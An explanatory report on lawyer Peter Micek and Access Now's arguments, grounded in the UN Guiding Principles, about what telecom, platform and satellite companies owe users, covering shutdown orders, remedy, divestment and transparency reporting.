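# Peter Micek on the human rights responsibilities of technology and AI companies

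## Peter Micek, Access Now and the UN Guiding Principles

Peter Micek is a New York lawyer and the general counsel of Access Now, an international non-profit that defends digital rights, meaning privacy, free expression and the other human rights that people exercise through phones and the internet. Much of his work concerns what telecom companies, social media platforms and AI developers owe to the people their businesses can harm. He and Access Now base their arguments on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council approved in 2011.

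Micek studied political science and journalism at Northwestern University and law at the University of San Francisco. According to *Peter Micek*, his staff page at Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, he defended independent journalists as a law student at the First Amendment Project, a press freedom law group. In 2010 he published "A Genealogy of Home Visits", a critique of the surveillance of at-risk communities. He now teaches internet governance part-time at Columbia. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists him as an affiliate on its *Governance of Technology & the Internet* page.

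Micek has two roles at Access Now. As general counsel, he leads the legal team, which manages risk to the organisation's own programmes, takes part in litigation and supports civil society groups that need legal help. In his other role, he works at the UN on rules for spyware, censorship and internet shutdowns. Sources differ on the title of this second role. The biography on Access Now's website, *Peter Micek, Esq*, still had "UN Policy Manager" in June 2026, while a 2024 UN Global Compact speaker biography and his Berkman Klein Center profile give his title as "UN Advocacy Manager". The latter is probably newer, because the Berkman Klein profile includes his recent research on sanctions and satellite internet, which the Access Now biography lacks. He has also led Access Now's work on business and human rights, according to the University of Oklahoma College of Law (2024).

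### Access Now, and who speaks for it

Access Now began during the 2009 Iranian election, when the government was blocking internet access and a team of technologists helped people get back online. It used the name "Access" in its early publications. It still runs a round-the-clock security helpline for activists and journalists, which by its own count has handled more than 10,000 cases. It also makes grants, lobbies governments and companies, and coordinates #KeepItOn, a coalition of more than 345 organisations against internet shutdowns. These are deliberate disruptions of internet or mobile service, usually on a government's order. Access Now has more than 130 staff on five continents. Foundations, development agencies, individuals and some companies fund it, although much of its work involves criticising companies. It publishes details of the support it receives and its audited accounts.

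Brett Solomon, a co-founder of Access Now, led the organisation until 2024. Arzu Geybulla and Alejandro Mayoral Baños have run it together since January 2026, according to Access Now's *Strengthening The Foundation* (2026). RightsCon, the organisation's large conference on technology and human rights, was due to open in Zambia in May 2026 but did not. Its organisers told Hendrix (2026), in *RightsCon Organizers Take Stock of What's Next After Zambia*, that Chinese diplomats had pressed the Zambian government over Taiwanese participants. The organisers learned through informal channels that the event could go ahead only if they excluded the Taiwanese participants and limited what speakers discussed, and they refused.

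Micek's name is on many documents, but some are better evidence of his views than others. The best evidence is what he said in person. According to Access Now's website, he challenged Vodafone at its July 2014 shareholder meeting to take a greater role in stopping government surveillance. Columbia SIPA quotes him on sanctions against Russia: "When you cut them off from American tech, they will find alternatives."

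Micek co-wrote most of his longer work. *Forgotten Pillar* (Micek and Landale, 2013) sets out the Telco Remedy Plan, guidance on how telecom companies can remedy the harm they do to users. *Holding Space for Human Rights* (Anthonio, Micek and colleagues, 2025), which has four authors, covers satellite internet. Access Now published both papers, and neither attributes passages to individual authors. A listing on his page of Access Now's website is even weaker evidence of what he himself wrote, because the organisation mixes its own posts there with outside news stories, such as one from October 2014 on Twitter's lawsuit against the US government.

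Some positions can be attributed only to Access Now. In July 2026 Laura O'Brien, another of its lawyers, told a UN meeting that Access Now and the #KeepItOn coalition had documented 313 internet shutdowns in 2025, and she called for UN recognition of the security flaws in AI tools. Access Now's *Oral Statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) does not name Micek, though he may well agree with all of it. He argues in public as the organisation's lawyer, and these documents don't show where he and Access Now differ, if they do.

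### The three pillars

John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, drafted the Guiding Principles for the UN after years of consultation with governments, companies and civil society. The 31 principles, each with a commentary, are grouped into three pillars known as "protect", "respect" and "remedy".

Under the first pillar of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a state must protect people in its territory or jurisdiction against abuse by others, including companies. It does this through laws, regulators, investigations and courts. A state can breach its obligations by failing to take appropriate steps to prevent harm by a private company, or to punish and redress it afterwards, but it is not automatically responsible for the harm itself.

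Under the second pillar, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm they are involved in. This responsibility applies to companies of every size and covers, at a minimum, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two main UN covenants and the core labour conventions. Good works do not offset harm, so a telecom company that helped a government silence its customers cannot make up for it by bringing the internet to remote villages.

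The third pillar is remedy for harm to people's rights, which can range from an explanation or an apology to compensation. States should provide courts and other complaint bodies. Companies should have their own grievance mechanisms, through which people who were harmed can complain and get an answer, but may not use them to keep anyone out of court. States bear most of the responsibility for remedy, which Micek and Landale saw as a problem in their own field, telecommunications, because the state has often ordered the abuse itself and its courts may be neither impartial nor safe for the person who complains.

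### Why "responsibility" and not "duty"

Under the Principles, states have a "duty" and companies have a "responsibility". International human rights law primarily binds states, and the Principles create no new obligations in international law, so they set a standard of expected conduct for companies. A company that ignores this standard falls short of what governments, investors and the public may expect, but no court can hold it liable on that ground alone, and liability remains a matter for national law.

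The standard still goes further than many national laws. It applies wherever a company operates, even if the local government is unable or unwilling to protect people's rights.

Companies can also face legal consequences if a state writes parts of the Principles into its own law, because the duty then comes from that law. Most countries prohibit complicity in a crime, and some allow criminal charges against companies for it. In international criminal law, the usual test for aiding a crime is whether someone knowingly gave practical help that had a substantial effect on the crime. Careful preparation should help a company show that it took every reasonable step to avoid involvement in an abuse, but the company should not assume that this will clear it of liability.

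Micek and Landale sometimes refer to telecom companies' "obligations" under the Principles. Advocates might naturally choose that word, but it is stronger than the text of the Principles supports.

### Due diligence, with a telecom example

The core of the second pillar is human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting the harm that a company may do to people's rights. Before it starts, the company's most senior leaders should approve a public commitment to respect those rights. The four stages can be illustrated with a hypothetical mobile operator that wants a licence in a country where elections are near and the interior ministry has cut phone networks before.

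The operator first assesses the danger by reading the licence terms on shutdowns, looking at what happened in earlier elections and asking the people who would lose most, such as journalists, election observers and hospitals. Under Principle 18 it should consult them directly, taking account of language and other barriers, or turn to independent experts and human rights defenders where it cannot. This kind of study, of how a product, market or decision affects people's rights, is called a human rights impact assessment. It has to measure the danger to the public as well as to the company. An ordinary business risk review might list a lost licence and a fall in the share price but omit obstructed emergency services, one of the effects of shutdowns that Micek and Landale describe.

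Next, the operator acts on what it found. Someone needs the authority and budget to do so, which in this case could mean that only head office may respond to a shutdown order. If the operator cannot address every problem at once, it should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. Keeping emergency numbers working would be among its first priorities.

The company then tracks the results, including how many orders came in, how long each outage lasted and whether emergency calls got through. Customer complaints are part of the evidence. Finally, the company tells the public enough to judge whether its response was adequate, without endangering customers or staff. Where the risk of severe harm is high, the United Nations commentary calls for formal reports.

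The operator should repeat its assessment before big decisions and when political tension rises, because conditions change. An assessment from the year it won the licence may be of little use in the week of the vote.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

If the election comes and the operator's customers in one city lose their connection, what the operator should do depends on how it became involved.

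If the company cut the city off on its own initiative, say to please the ministry, it caused the harm. It should stop and provide remedy or cooperate in providing it.

If the ministry ordered the shutdown and the operator's engineers carried it out, the operator contributed to the harm. It should end its own part and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. Leverage is a company's power to change the conduct of a government or business partner that causes harm. The operator's responsibility here also includes remedy.

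The ministry may instead have given its order to a separate firm that rents the operator its international connection. The operator's staff did nothing, but its customers are still offline. The harm is directly linked to the operator's service through a business relationship. The operator should still try to prevent or reduce the harm, but Principle 22 does not require it to provide remedy itself. It may take a role in doing so.

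Real cases are not always this easy to classify. Under the Principles, a company's activities include omissions, so an operator that knew for months what its supplier would do and never raised the matter might have contributed to the harm. The Principles give no exact test for when an omission counts as a contribution. One could also argue that engineers who switch off a network cause the outage, whoever gave the order. Micek and Landale generally write of a telecom company's "contribution" in such cases, which leaves some of the blame with the state.

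A single operator usually has little leverage over a ministry, but it can try to gain some by acting together with its competitors or by offering the ministry training or incentives. If nothing works, it should consider ending the relationship, but only after weighing the harm that leaving would do. This is a difficult decision for a telecom company because shutting down also disconnects its customers, perhaps for good. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the operator needs to see change before it decides whether to leave. If it stays while the abuse continues, it should be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm, and it must be ready to accept the consequences of staying, including legal ones.

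### When local law conflicts with human rights

The ministry's order may be lawful under the country's own laws and still violate international human rights law. Under Principle 23, a company should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised rights wherever it operates. When it cannot do both, it should "seek ways to honour" the principles behind those rights. According to the UN commentary, it should do so as far as circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate its efforts.

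Simple obedience falls short of Principle 23, but the principle does not require the company to break the law. The operator in the example could ask for the order in writing with its legal basis, challenge it in court, press for it to cover a smaller area and a shorter time, and, if the law allows, tell customers why their phones have stopped working. Principle 23 does not list these steps, but its wording seems to require this sort of action from a telecom company.

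The rule is stricter for gross human rights abuses. A company should treat the risk of causing or contributing to them as a legal compliance issue, because victims may be able to sue it in other countries and some countries that have adopted the International Criminal Court's rules apply them to companies. Directors and employees may also be personally liable. If the operator has reason to think security forces will use the blackout to hide killings, its lawyers need to consider whether carrying out the order could make the company complicit in a crime.

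Much depends on what counts as "possible in the circumstances". An operator whose local staff face arrest and an operator that fears only for its profits can both claim they did all they could, and the Principles set up no body to judge those claims. They also do not list the orders that a company should refuse. Access tried to give the telecom industry more specific guidance in its Telco Action Plan.

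## Telecom companies and government shutdown orders, from 2011

### Egypt in January and February 2011

Protests against President Hosni Mubarak broke out across Egypt on 25 January 2011. On the evening of 27 January, officials ordered the country's four main internet providers (Telecom Egypt, Link Egypt, Vodafone/Raya and Etisalat Misr) and its three main mobile companies (Vodafone Egypt, Mobinil and Etisalat) to cut their services. All of them promptly complied, according to a case study in Access Now's *Telco Action Plan*, and their customers had no warning.

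The mobile companies said the next day that they had no choice. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Egypt orders mobile phone carriers to suspend service* (2011), Vodafone said that Egyptian law gave the authorities the right to issue the order "and we are obliged to comply with it". The companies also cited their licences but didn't publish the terms. A Vodafone spokesman soon added, in a story carried by Antara News, that the authorities could have closed the network themselves, and that service would then have taken much longer to restore.

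Voice calls came back on 29 January, mobile data and wired internet on 2 February, and text messaging on 5 February. Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

While customers still could not send texts, the government made the three mobile companies send out its own messages. One, received by an Associated Press reporter on 30 January, called on Egypt's "honest and loyal men to confront the traitors and criminals". Satter (2011), in *Vodafone*, reported that the message showed only "Vodafone" as its sender. On 3 February Vodafone said that emergency powers allowed the authorities to order such messages, that no operator had written them and that it had protested. Zawya (2011) quoted the company's demand that every message be "clearly attributable to the originator".

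None of the operators resisted these orders at first. But after talks with the US and British governments, Vodafone refused a later request to send a propaganda text, and the Egyptian government made no more such requests. So at least one kind of order was negotiable. This is weaker evidence that Vodafone could have refused the shutdown itself, because it had consulted both governments by the time it refused the text, and the regime probably cared less about propaganda texts than about shutting down the network.

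In February Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, asked the companies how they had made their decisions. Vodafone, LINKdotNet and Noor Group replied, but Etisalat and Telecom Egypt did not, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Egypt*.

### The procedure in the Telco Action Plan

Access drafted a five-step plan for telecom companies in early 2011, partly in reaction to how the companies had handled government requests during the Arab Spring. It released a ten-step version in March 2012. The plan has no named author, so it is evidence of Access's position, not Micek's. Much of the plan draws on the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and rights groups.

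Under the plan, a company adopts a public human rights policy, which the Guiding Principles also call for, before it enters a country. It then reviews the local laws that the government could use to cut service, block content or obtain customer data, still before entry. It checks whether those laws are vague or overbroad, whether their aims are legitimate and whether the means are necessary and proportionate. It should stay out of countries with egregious restrictions.

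The company next negotiates its licence. It tries to include human rights protections, rejects clauses that would give the state unrestricted "backdoor" access to the network, and limits the grounds on which the state can order a shutdown. If its existing licence lacks these protections, it should try to renegotiate. It also publishes the terms as far as the law permits, which the Egyptian operators had not done.

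When an order arrives, the company's default is to refuse. It asks for the order in writing, with the legal basis and the name and title of the responsible official, and insists on a valid court order or warrant. It then checks whether the restriction is necessary and proportionate to a clearly defined, legitimate public purpose. National security and public order can qualify, but only if the government shows a direct and immediate connection between the shutdown and that purpose.

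Kaye (2017), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, applied the same tests to shutdowns in general. David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, found that shutdowns invariably fail the necessity test, often because they work against their stated purpose. During the 2011 disturbances in London, for example, the authorities used social media to identify offenders and spread accurate information. Kaye also found shutdowns generally disproportionate, since they cut people off from emergency services, health information and mobile banking. When the Philippines shut down mobile networks for the Pope's 2015 visit, the outage reached well beyond his route.

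The company's next step depends on the order. If the order conflicts with local law, the company refuses. If it is vague, the company seeks clarification, reads it as narrowly as possible or challenges it in court. The hardest case is an order that is valid under local law but violates international human rights law. Before deciding, the company weighs the danger to people's rights if it complies against the legal and operational risks of resisting, and presses the government to withdraw or narrow the order. The plan lists "direct resistance" as a last resort but doesn't strictly require it, so a company could follow every step and still cut service. In that case, it should cut as little as possible for as short a time as possible. It should never agree to cut off emergency services.

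A company should tell customers about a restriction as quickly as possible, including whether a government asked for it. Afterwards, it should publish its response where the law allows and review whether it did enough.

There is an exception for emergencies, when a company may be unable to follow the other steps because it believes in good faith that there is a specific, credible threat to life or to its employees' security. It should have a separate policy ready for such cases. A general worry about what the government might do would not qualify, though the company itself judges whether the threat is credible.

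Access applied the plan to Egypt and concluded, on the information it had, that the companies should have refused both the shutdown and the text messages. It also praised them for shutting down in a way that let them restore service quickly. That praise is in tension with its conclusion, because restoring service quickly was part of Vodafone's argument for complying.

The plan's other case study, from Pakistan, is more encouraging. In November 2011 the country's telecom regulator gave mobile operators a week to block texts containing any of 1,695 words and phrases, including "deposit" and "lotion". The operators, the press and civil society groups objected, and a week after issuing the order the regulator described it as "preliminary advice", though it still intended to draw up a shorter list. Access praised the operators for sending the regulator comments on its plans after a meeting in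 October, but thought they should have made them public.

### Micek and the 2015 declaration

On 4 May 2015 the UN's expert on freedom of expression adopted a declaration on free expression in conflict situations, jointly with counterparts from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. Micek and his colleague Deji Olukotun called it a "historic statement" in *UN experts declare govt. shutdown of communication systems & internet* (2015). They took it to mean that governments could no longer justify ordering telecom companies to cut service "in the face of social unrest or protest", and said corporations should build the findings into their own work. The full post, Access Now's *Internet kill switches are a violation of human rights law* (2015), applied the declaration to protesters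 "from Burundi to Baltimore". Burundi's government appeared to have just ordered telecom companies to block Twitter, WhatsApp and Viber.

Paragraph 4(c) of the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and Responses to Conflict Situations* lists communications "kill switches" among the measures that "can never be justified under human rights law". Other administrative restrictions are acceptable if they have a basis in law, protect a legitimate interest and are necessary to protect it.

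The declaration offers less support on protests and companies. It covers systematic or targeted attacks on free expression, and states' responses to them, in contexts that include armed conflict, terrorism and organised crime. Protest is not a listed context, although a ban that applies even in war could hardly be weaker in peacetime. The declaration does not mention telecom companies. It holds non-state actors responsible when they break domestic law, international humanitarian law or international criminal law, and an operator that obeyed a locally valid order would usually break none of these. The case for corporate responsibility therefore has to rest on other sources, mainly the UN Guiding Principles.

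The absolute ban also predated 2015. In June 2011 the same four offices declared that shutting down the internet for whole populations "can never be justified, including on public order or national security grounds". Access Now (2026) quotes this declaration in a brief to Kazakhstan's Constitutional Court. Because the 2011 declaration mentions public order, it supports Micek and Olukotun's point about protests better than the text they were writing about.

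Courts have been more cautious. According to the same brief, India's Supreme Court held in 2020 that the state may consider a complete suspension of telecom services only if it is "necessary" and "unavoidable". In 2023 the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS used the three-part test to find Guinea's shutdown during protests in October 2020 unlawful. Under tests like these, a company that receives a shutdown order has to judge the government's reasons, perhaps within hours. If there were an absolute ban, the company would already know that the order violates human rights.

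### Do operators have a choice?

Licences and local law leave an operator no choice in one sense, because it may lose its licence or face prosecution if it refuses an order. But the operator agreed to the licence in the first place, and the plan's advice on negotiating terms is meant for the period when it can still bargain. A legal power to issue orders also doesn't settle whether a particular order is lawful, or whether the company tried to narrow it. In *How should Internet and Phone Companies respond in Egypt?* (2011), the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) accepted that companies must normally follow the state's rules, but wrote that thinking about corporate responsibility had moved beyond Vodafone's "no other choice" explanation.

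Vodafone's practical argument is harder to answer. States can cut off an operator without its help. Iraq's communications regulator did so in 2025 when it suspended the internet access of Korek Telecom, a mobile operator in the Kurdistan region. The regulator cited unpaid debts, and the company called the move political. If a government really can do the same damage for longer on its own, refusing may leave customers worse off. But Egyptian officials chose to go through seven operators even though, by Vodafone's account, they could have closed its network themselves. This suggests that the companies' cooperation was at least useful to the officials, which would give operators some bargaining power.

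Staff safety is the most serious defence operators give for complying with shutdown orders. Solis, writing for Ranking Digital Rights, which assesses technology companies' human rights policies, reported that operators say refusal would endanger their employees or infrastructure. Governments also use informal channels to make operators disrupt their own services and then falsely blame technical problems. Outsiders can then rarely tell whether a company faced a real threat or gave in easily. This is a good reason to insist on a written order, which helps to show later who was responsible even if it doesn't stop the shutdown.

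Access Now's favourite example of a refusal comes from Guinea and involved a request for customer data rather than a shutdown order. On 6 January 2016 the telecom regulator wrote to mobile companies that it planned a control centre for all voice and data traffic, to measure calls, tax the companies and certify their revenue. It wanted every call record and all subscriber data for December. The records would show who had called whom and when, and could include locations. Human Rights Watch (2016) reported that the letter went to the country's four major operators.

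Three of them, Orange, MTN and Cellcom, refused together on 19 January. According to Access Now's *Telcos find backbone, deny Guinea's request for users' data*, the companies told the government that its request had a "total absence of legal basis" and violated privacy protections in the constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also argued that the control centre went beyond the country's telecom law. At a meeting two days later, the regulator's representatives said they would build the centre with or without the companies. The government threatened a fine of about $640, but it was unclear whether this was per day or per user.

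Access Now credited the companies with following several of the plan's recommendations, including joint action and contact with civil society, but did not report whether the companies kept refusing. On 4 February, Human Rights Watch was still asking the prime minister, in *Protecting the privacy of personal data in the telecommunications sector* (2016), whether the regulator had obtained the data.

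The operators had advantages that a company facing a shutdown order usually lacks. They had almost two weeks to reply, they could argue that the request had no basis in Guinean law, and they had a commercial reason to resist a new system for taxing them. Their refusal also did not prevent later blocking. Xynou (2023), in *Guinea blocked WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook, Twitter, Instagram, and YouTube*, found signs that some Guinean internet providers began blocking these platforms on 24 November 2023. The blocks lasted about three months.

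The Democratic Republic of the Congo is closer to the Egyptian case. In January 2015 its government responded to protests by ordering a full shutdown of internet and text traffic. The operators complied, "albeit reluctantly", in Access Now's words. No operator in Egypt or the Congo openly defied a shutdown order and kept its network running. Operators did push back in Egypt, Pakistan and Guinea, but over propaganda, filtering and customer data.

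### More shutdowns, and a brief to a court

Orders like these have become much more common. Access Now recorded 15 shutdowns in 2015 and 56 in 2016, according to Kaye. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted a record 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, including 95 in Myanmar and 65 in India. Armed conflict was the leading trigger, with 125 shutdowns, and 70 coincided with grave abuses such as killings or torture. Rosson and Anthonio thank Micek as a contributor.

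Access Now's yearly total measures how often shutdowns happen better than how much harm they do, because a block on one messaging app and a national blackout can each count as one shutdown. Part of the long-term rise may come from better monitoring, since the #KeepItOn coalition grew from about 70 organisations in 2016 to more than 366. Access Now also revises old totals when new evidence appears, and has raised its figure for 2023 from 283 to 289 and for 2024 from 296 to 304. The latest count is probably too low as well. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) lists 20 shutdowns by Russian authorities in 2025, but early information pointed to hundreds or thousands.

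Access Now has taken its argument about companies to court. The Kazakhstan brief, dated 26 February 2026, supports a challenge to the part of the country's communications law that permits shutdowns, including the one in January 2022. It lists two of Micek's colleagues, Natalia Krapiva and Anastasiya Zhyrmont, as contacts and does not name him.

In the section on private companies, Access Now argues that states cannot carry out shutdowns without these companies' cooperation. It says a company violates the Guiding Principles if it systematically complies with overbroad, disproportionate requests that conflict with international standards, or if it has no human rights policy, due diligence or public reporting. The section's heading is broader, covering any private company that facilitates a shutdown.

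This position is firmer than the 2012 plan, and Access Now does not discuss the operators' best arguments, which concern Principle 23, on conflicts between local law and human rights, and threats to staff. The claim that states need the companies is also too strong. Rosson and Anthonio describe shutdowns by airstrike, signal jamming and cyberattack, and 18 shutdowns in 2025 came from outside the affected country or territory.

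The brief asks the court to strike down the law, not to penalise any operator. A ruling against the law could still affect operators, because an order to cut service would then have no basis in that law, and under the Telco Action Plan a company should refuse an order that conflicts with local law.

### Satellite internet

A satellite company may have no staff or cables in a country whose government wants people offline, and so avoid some of the pressure that operators usually face. Micek was working on this issue by November 2020, when he co-organised *The promises and perils of satellite internet*, a session on satellite internet and human rights at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The February 2025 paper he co-wrote is mainly about satellites in low Earth orbit, which are closer to the ground than older communications satellites and can carry data with less delay.

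Anthonio and colleagues doubted that these satellite services would defeat deliberate shutdowns. Governments can jam signals, and they can make satellite companies sell through local internet providers, which are subject to the same licences and orders as before. Satellite companies can also give way to pressure. After Iran persuaded a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, to call on the US and Norway to disable Starlink terminals in Iran, Starlink deleted Iranian users' accounts. The terminals' signals can also reveal exactly where someone is hiding.

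The paper recommends that satellite companies carry out human rights due diligence on matters such as encryption and government interception, adopt consistent and public rules for dealing with states, and plan for conflicts and disasters. It also recommends keeping channels open to aid workers and human rights groups. Some of this repeats what Access told telecom companies in 2012, but the concern about corporate power is stronger. If a whole region depends on one satellite provider, the provider's owner can raise prices or cut people off without any government order.

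Governments have begun to shut down satellite links as well as other networks. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 shutdowns of low-orbit services in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024. They want providers to plan capacity and rapid activation for crisis zones as well as profitable markets, and governments to remove licensing barriers. In the 2025 paper, they do not say whether a company should keep serving people after their government has banned it. This may be the most important question for a satellite operator, since continuing service could break local law and put at risk the customers it wants to help.

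## Remedy and public reporting by companies, from 2013

The Telco Action Plan mostly covers what a company should do before and during a government order. It offers little to a customer who is already in prison because the police read her text messages. In May 2013 Micek and Landale tried to address this with the Telco Remedy Plan, which sets out ten steps for telecom companies that may contribute to abuses.

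They called remedy the "forgotten pillar" because people who applied the UN Guiding Principles to technology had focused on preventing harm and barely explored what companies owe people afterwards. The consulting firm BSR had written a guide to the Principles for technology companies that didn't mention remedy. Remedy is difficult partly because these harms are hard to measure. Lost privacy is less visible than an oil spill and harder to price than lost wages. There was also little case law on how much blame a telecom company bears when its cooperation leads to someone's arrest or torture.

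### The ten steps

Three of the steps are about procedure. Before it enters a market, a company should check whether the courts work and whether local law, its licence or its business partners would stop people from complaining. If people could not complain safely and the company has no leverage to change that, it should reconsider its plans. It should also set up a grievance mechanism that people know about and can use without reprisals, if necessary in a nearby country with stronger protections. It shouldn't just wait for complaints, since many people never learn that someone has tapped their phone. When complaints arrive, the company should acknowledge them quickly, pass serious ones to senior managers and allow appeals.

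The other seven steps are forms of remedy, which Micek and Landale put in order of "increasing gravity":

4. Stop or change the activity that contributes to the harm.
5. Interview the staff and executives involved, find out whether they broke the policy or the policy itself failed, and revise it and retrain people.
6. Preserve evidence and publish it when appropriate, especially if victims can't get a remedy yet.
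7. Consult the people affected, acknowledge the company's part and apologise where appropriate.
8. Submit to an independent investigation, or to continuing oversight if the abuse is repeated or systemic.
9. Organise or join regional or industry bodies that deal with systemic abuses.
10. Compensate victims and communities, perhaps from an industry fund like the International Criminal Court's Trust Fund for Victims.

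Micek and Landale thought that an explanation and a credible promise not to do it again would often be enough, since not every step suits every case.

"Gravity" here means the burden on the company, which is a poor guide to what victims need. Joining an industry body ranks above an apology, though it may do nothing for someone already in prison. Preserving evidence ranks near the bottom, but it could be the most useful step when the state denies any part in the surveillance.

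### TeliaSonera

The plan's case study is TeliaSonera, a Swedish telecom company that then had 170 million subscribers. In 2012 the Swedish television programme Uppdrag Granskning revealed that the company let security agencies in several former Soviet countries connect directly to its networks, which allowed them to read messages, listen to calls and locate phones. News reports linked this access to the arrests of opposition members.

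Micek and Landale compared the company's response with their own steps:

| Steps | What TeliaSonera did or promised | What Micek and Landale still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1: due diligence | Reviewed the region's interception rules and asked Turkcell, co-owner of the subsidiaries, to do the same | Publication of the results |
| 2: grievance mechanism | None listed | Safe, anonymous channels for users and staff, with access to a forum in Sweden or the region |
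| 3: response | Promised to publicise shutdowns and blocked content where secrecy rules allowed | Channels through which people could report harm before it escalated |
| 4 and 5: changes in practice | Committed to human rights impact assessments and moved decisions on shutdown requests above local management | Cooperation with police that met human rights standards |
| 7: acknowledgement | None listed | Contact with the people who had come forward as victims |
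| 8: outside review | Hired a law firm to investigate corruption and the Danish Institute for Human Rights to review its impact assessment | Reviews with local civil society groups |
| 9: industry bodies | Took a leading role in the Telecommunications Industry Dialogue | Pressure on other companies to set up grievance mechanisms |
| 10: compensation | None listed | Compensation where necessary |

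The gaps are in the steps that would have reached victims most directly. Micek and Landale concluded that TeliaSonera had focused on its internal policies, and it was unclear to them whether its efforts reached the people affected or gave them any effective remedy. They relied on the company's press releases and annual report, so some of the reforms in the table may have been little more than promises.

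The paper's business case for remedy is weaker. Micek and Landale argued that companies that ignore complaints lose customers and investors and use up executives' time. They pointed out that TeliaSonera's chief executive resigned and that Mozilla considered refusing to make its Firefox browser trust the company's new root certificate, which vouches for the identity of websites. But the resignation followed an investigation into alleged corruption in Uzbekistan, so it is poor evidence of how much the surveillance hurt the company. They admitted that nobody had studied or quantified the cost of inaction for telecom companies, and drew on other sectors, such as mining and oil, to argue that early grievance mechanisms save money.

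### Leaving a country or selling the business

Micek and Landale argued that a company contributing directly to systematic, continuing abuse must at least consider leaving. They treated leaving as a last resort. The company should first consider the severity of the abuse, its own part in it, the safety of its staff, and whether users can get a remedy locally. It should also ask whether it could suspend service temporarily without lasting harm, whether it faces sanctions or other outside pressure, and whether a credible threat to leave would make the government back down. They gave no formula for weighing these factors and asked others to research more of them.

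They objected much more strongly to "disposal", in which a company sells or spins off a controversial business instead of ending the abuse. Disposal gives past victims nothing and leaves current customers exposed. It also makes it harder to find out who is responsible, particularly because the new owner is often a private company that publishes less.

Telenor's conduct in Myanmar later tested this argument. After the 2021 coup, the Norwegian telecom company's subsidiary there gave the military junta call logs and location data of suspected opponents. Ndiwalana's *Telcos hang up on multistakeholder accountability to facilitate government demands* reports that Telenor admitted this in 2026 in response to legal action, and that activists blamed the handovers for arrests and executions. Telenor had sold the subsidiary in 2022 to Lebanon's M1 Group, which passed the subsidiary's operations to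 a conglomerate linked to the military. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Telenor ASA* (2026), Norway's contact point for the OECD's guidelines on responsible business found in 2024 that Telenor had breached international due diligence standards in Myanmar. The corporate watchdog SOMO had brought a complaint about the sale on behalf of 474 Myanmar groups, according to its *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*.

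In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit sued Telenor in Norway on behalf of more than 1,200 people, according to DVB's *Telenor faces lawsuit over claims it exposed Myanmar customers’ data* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that the suit seeks €9,000 for each customer whose data Telenor's Myanmar subsidiary shared, or about €11 million for 1,200 people. Telenor responded that the law required it to comply and that refusing could have endangered its employees, and the case is still open.

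Events in Myanmar support much of the objection to selling. Ndiwalana noted that when reports later alleged that an internet provider there had bought censorship and surveillance technology, there were no legal channels left to check them. But Telenor could still be sued in Norway after the sale, and the lawsuit concerns data that it handed over while it still owned the network. If it had stayed, it would probably have received more orders to hand over data. The objection is a reason against selling, but it doesn't include a better option for a company in Telenor's position.

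### Transparency reports and the 2017 chapter

Under step 2 of the Remedy Plan, telecom companies should also publish regular transparency reports listing the government requests they received for user data or content removal and how they answered. *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* (Ross, 2026) recounts that Google published the first such report in 2010, partly because of its commitments to the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Only two technology companies published these reports in 2012. By 2020 there were 71, according to *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022).

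Much of the growth came after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed how much data American agencies were collecting from phone and internet companies. In a 2017 chapter on non-financial disclosure in the technology sector (DOI 10.1007/978-3-319-47852-4_13), Micek and D. D. Aydin wrote that companies first published these reports to reassure customers and privacy advocates, but that the public came to expect them after 2013. They traced the practice to financial regulation, human rights norms and corporate social responsibility, and cited precedents such as the campaign against sweatshops in the 1990s. They saw transparency as a basis for more ethical conduct as well as a way to calm worried users.

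They also discussed what companies leave out of their reports because the law forbids disclosure or because they choose not to disclose it. US companies, for example, could publish only a range for the number of national security orders they received. Some used a "warrant canary", a statement that they had received no secret order, which they would delete if one arrived.

Later research shows how much these limits matter. British law bars telecom companies from publishing figures on interception warrants. Ballard and Parsons found that two Canadian companies, Shaw and Videotron, reported requests in bands of 0 to 100, so readers can't tell from such a band whether the company received any. Direct access is worse because when a security agency can connect to the network without asking, as in the TeliaSonera case, the company has no request to count and no chance to warn the customer.

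Companies also make questionable choices about what to report. The first transparency report from MTN, a South African telecom company, showed that Iran made by far the most demands for user data. MTN then replaced it with a version that omitted the Iranian figures, according to Ndiwalana. MTN argues that its 49% stake doesn't let it control its Iranian affiliate, but that doesn't explain why it removed figures it already had. Social media companies rarely count cases in which officials report a post for breaking the platform's own rules, although the platform might never have noticed the post otherwise.

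Micek and Aydin proposed standardising transparency reports and extending them to more of the decisions that companies make about content and user data. Three years later, in Access Now's *The what, why, and who of transparency reporting*, Oribhabor and Micek (2020) called for every company that handles user data, including carmakers and hotels, to report at least once a year. They said the reports should cover requests from governments and private parties, orders to block content or shut down networks, and the company's enforcement of its own rules. If local law prevents full disclosure, they said, the company should publish what it can.

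Company reports still lack some useful categories. OpenAI and Anthropic now report government demands, but Ross found no sign that companies disclose whether a government tried to change an AI system's training data or safeguards.

### Access Now's Transparency Reporting Index

Access Now has collected these reports in its Transparency Reporting Index since 2014. At first, the index included only companies that published figures on government requests. It now also includes companies that report only on how they moderate content because, as Access Now explained in *Transparency Reporting Index 2025* (2025), platforms themselves can put people's rights at serious risk. Access Now does not accept reports without statistics, and it excludes the Israeli spyware company NSO Group, arguing that transparency cannot make some products compatible with human rights.

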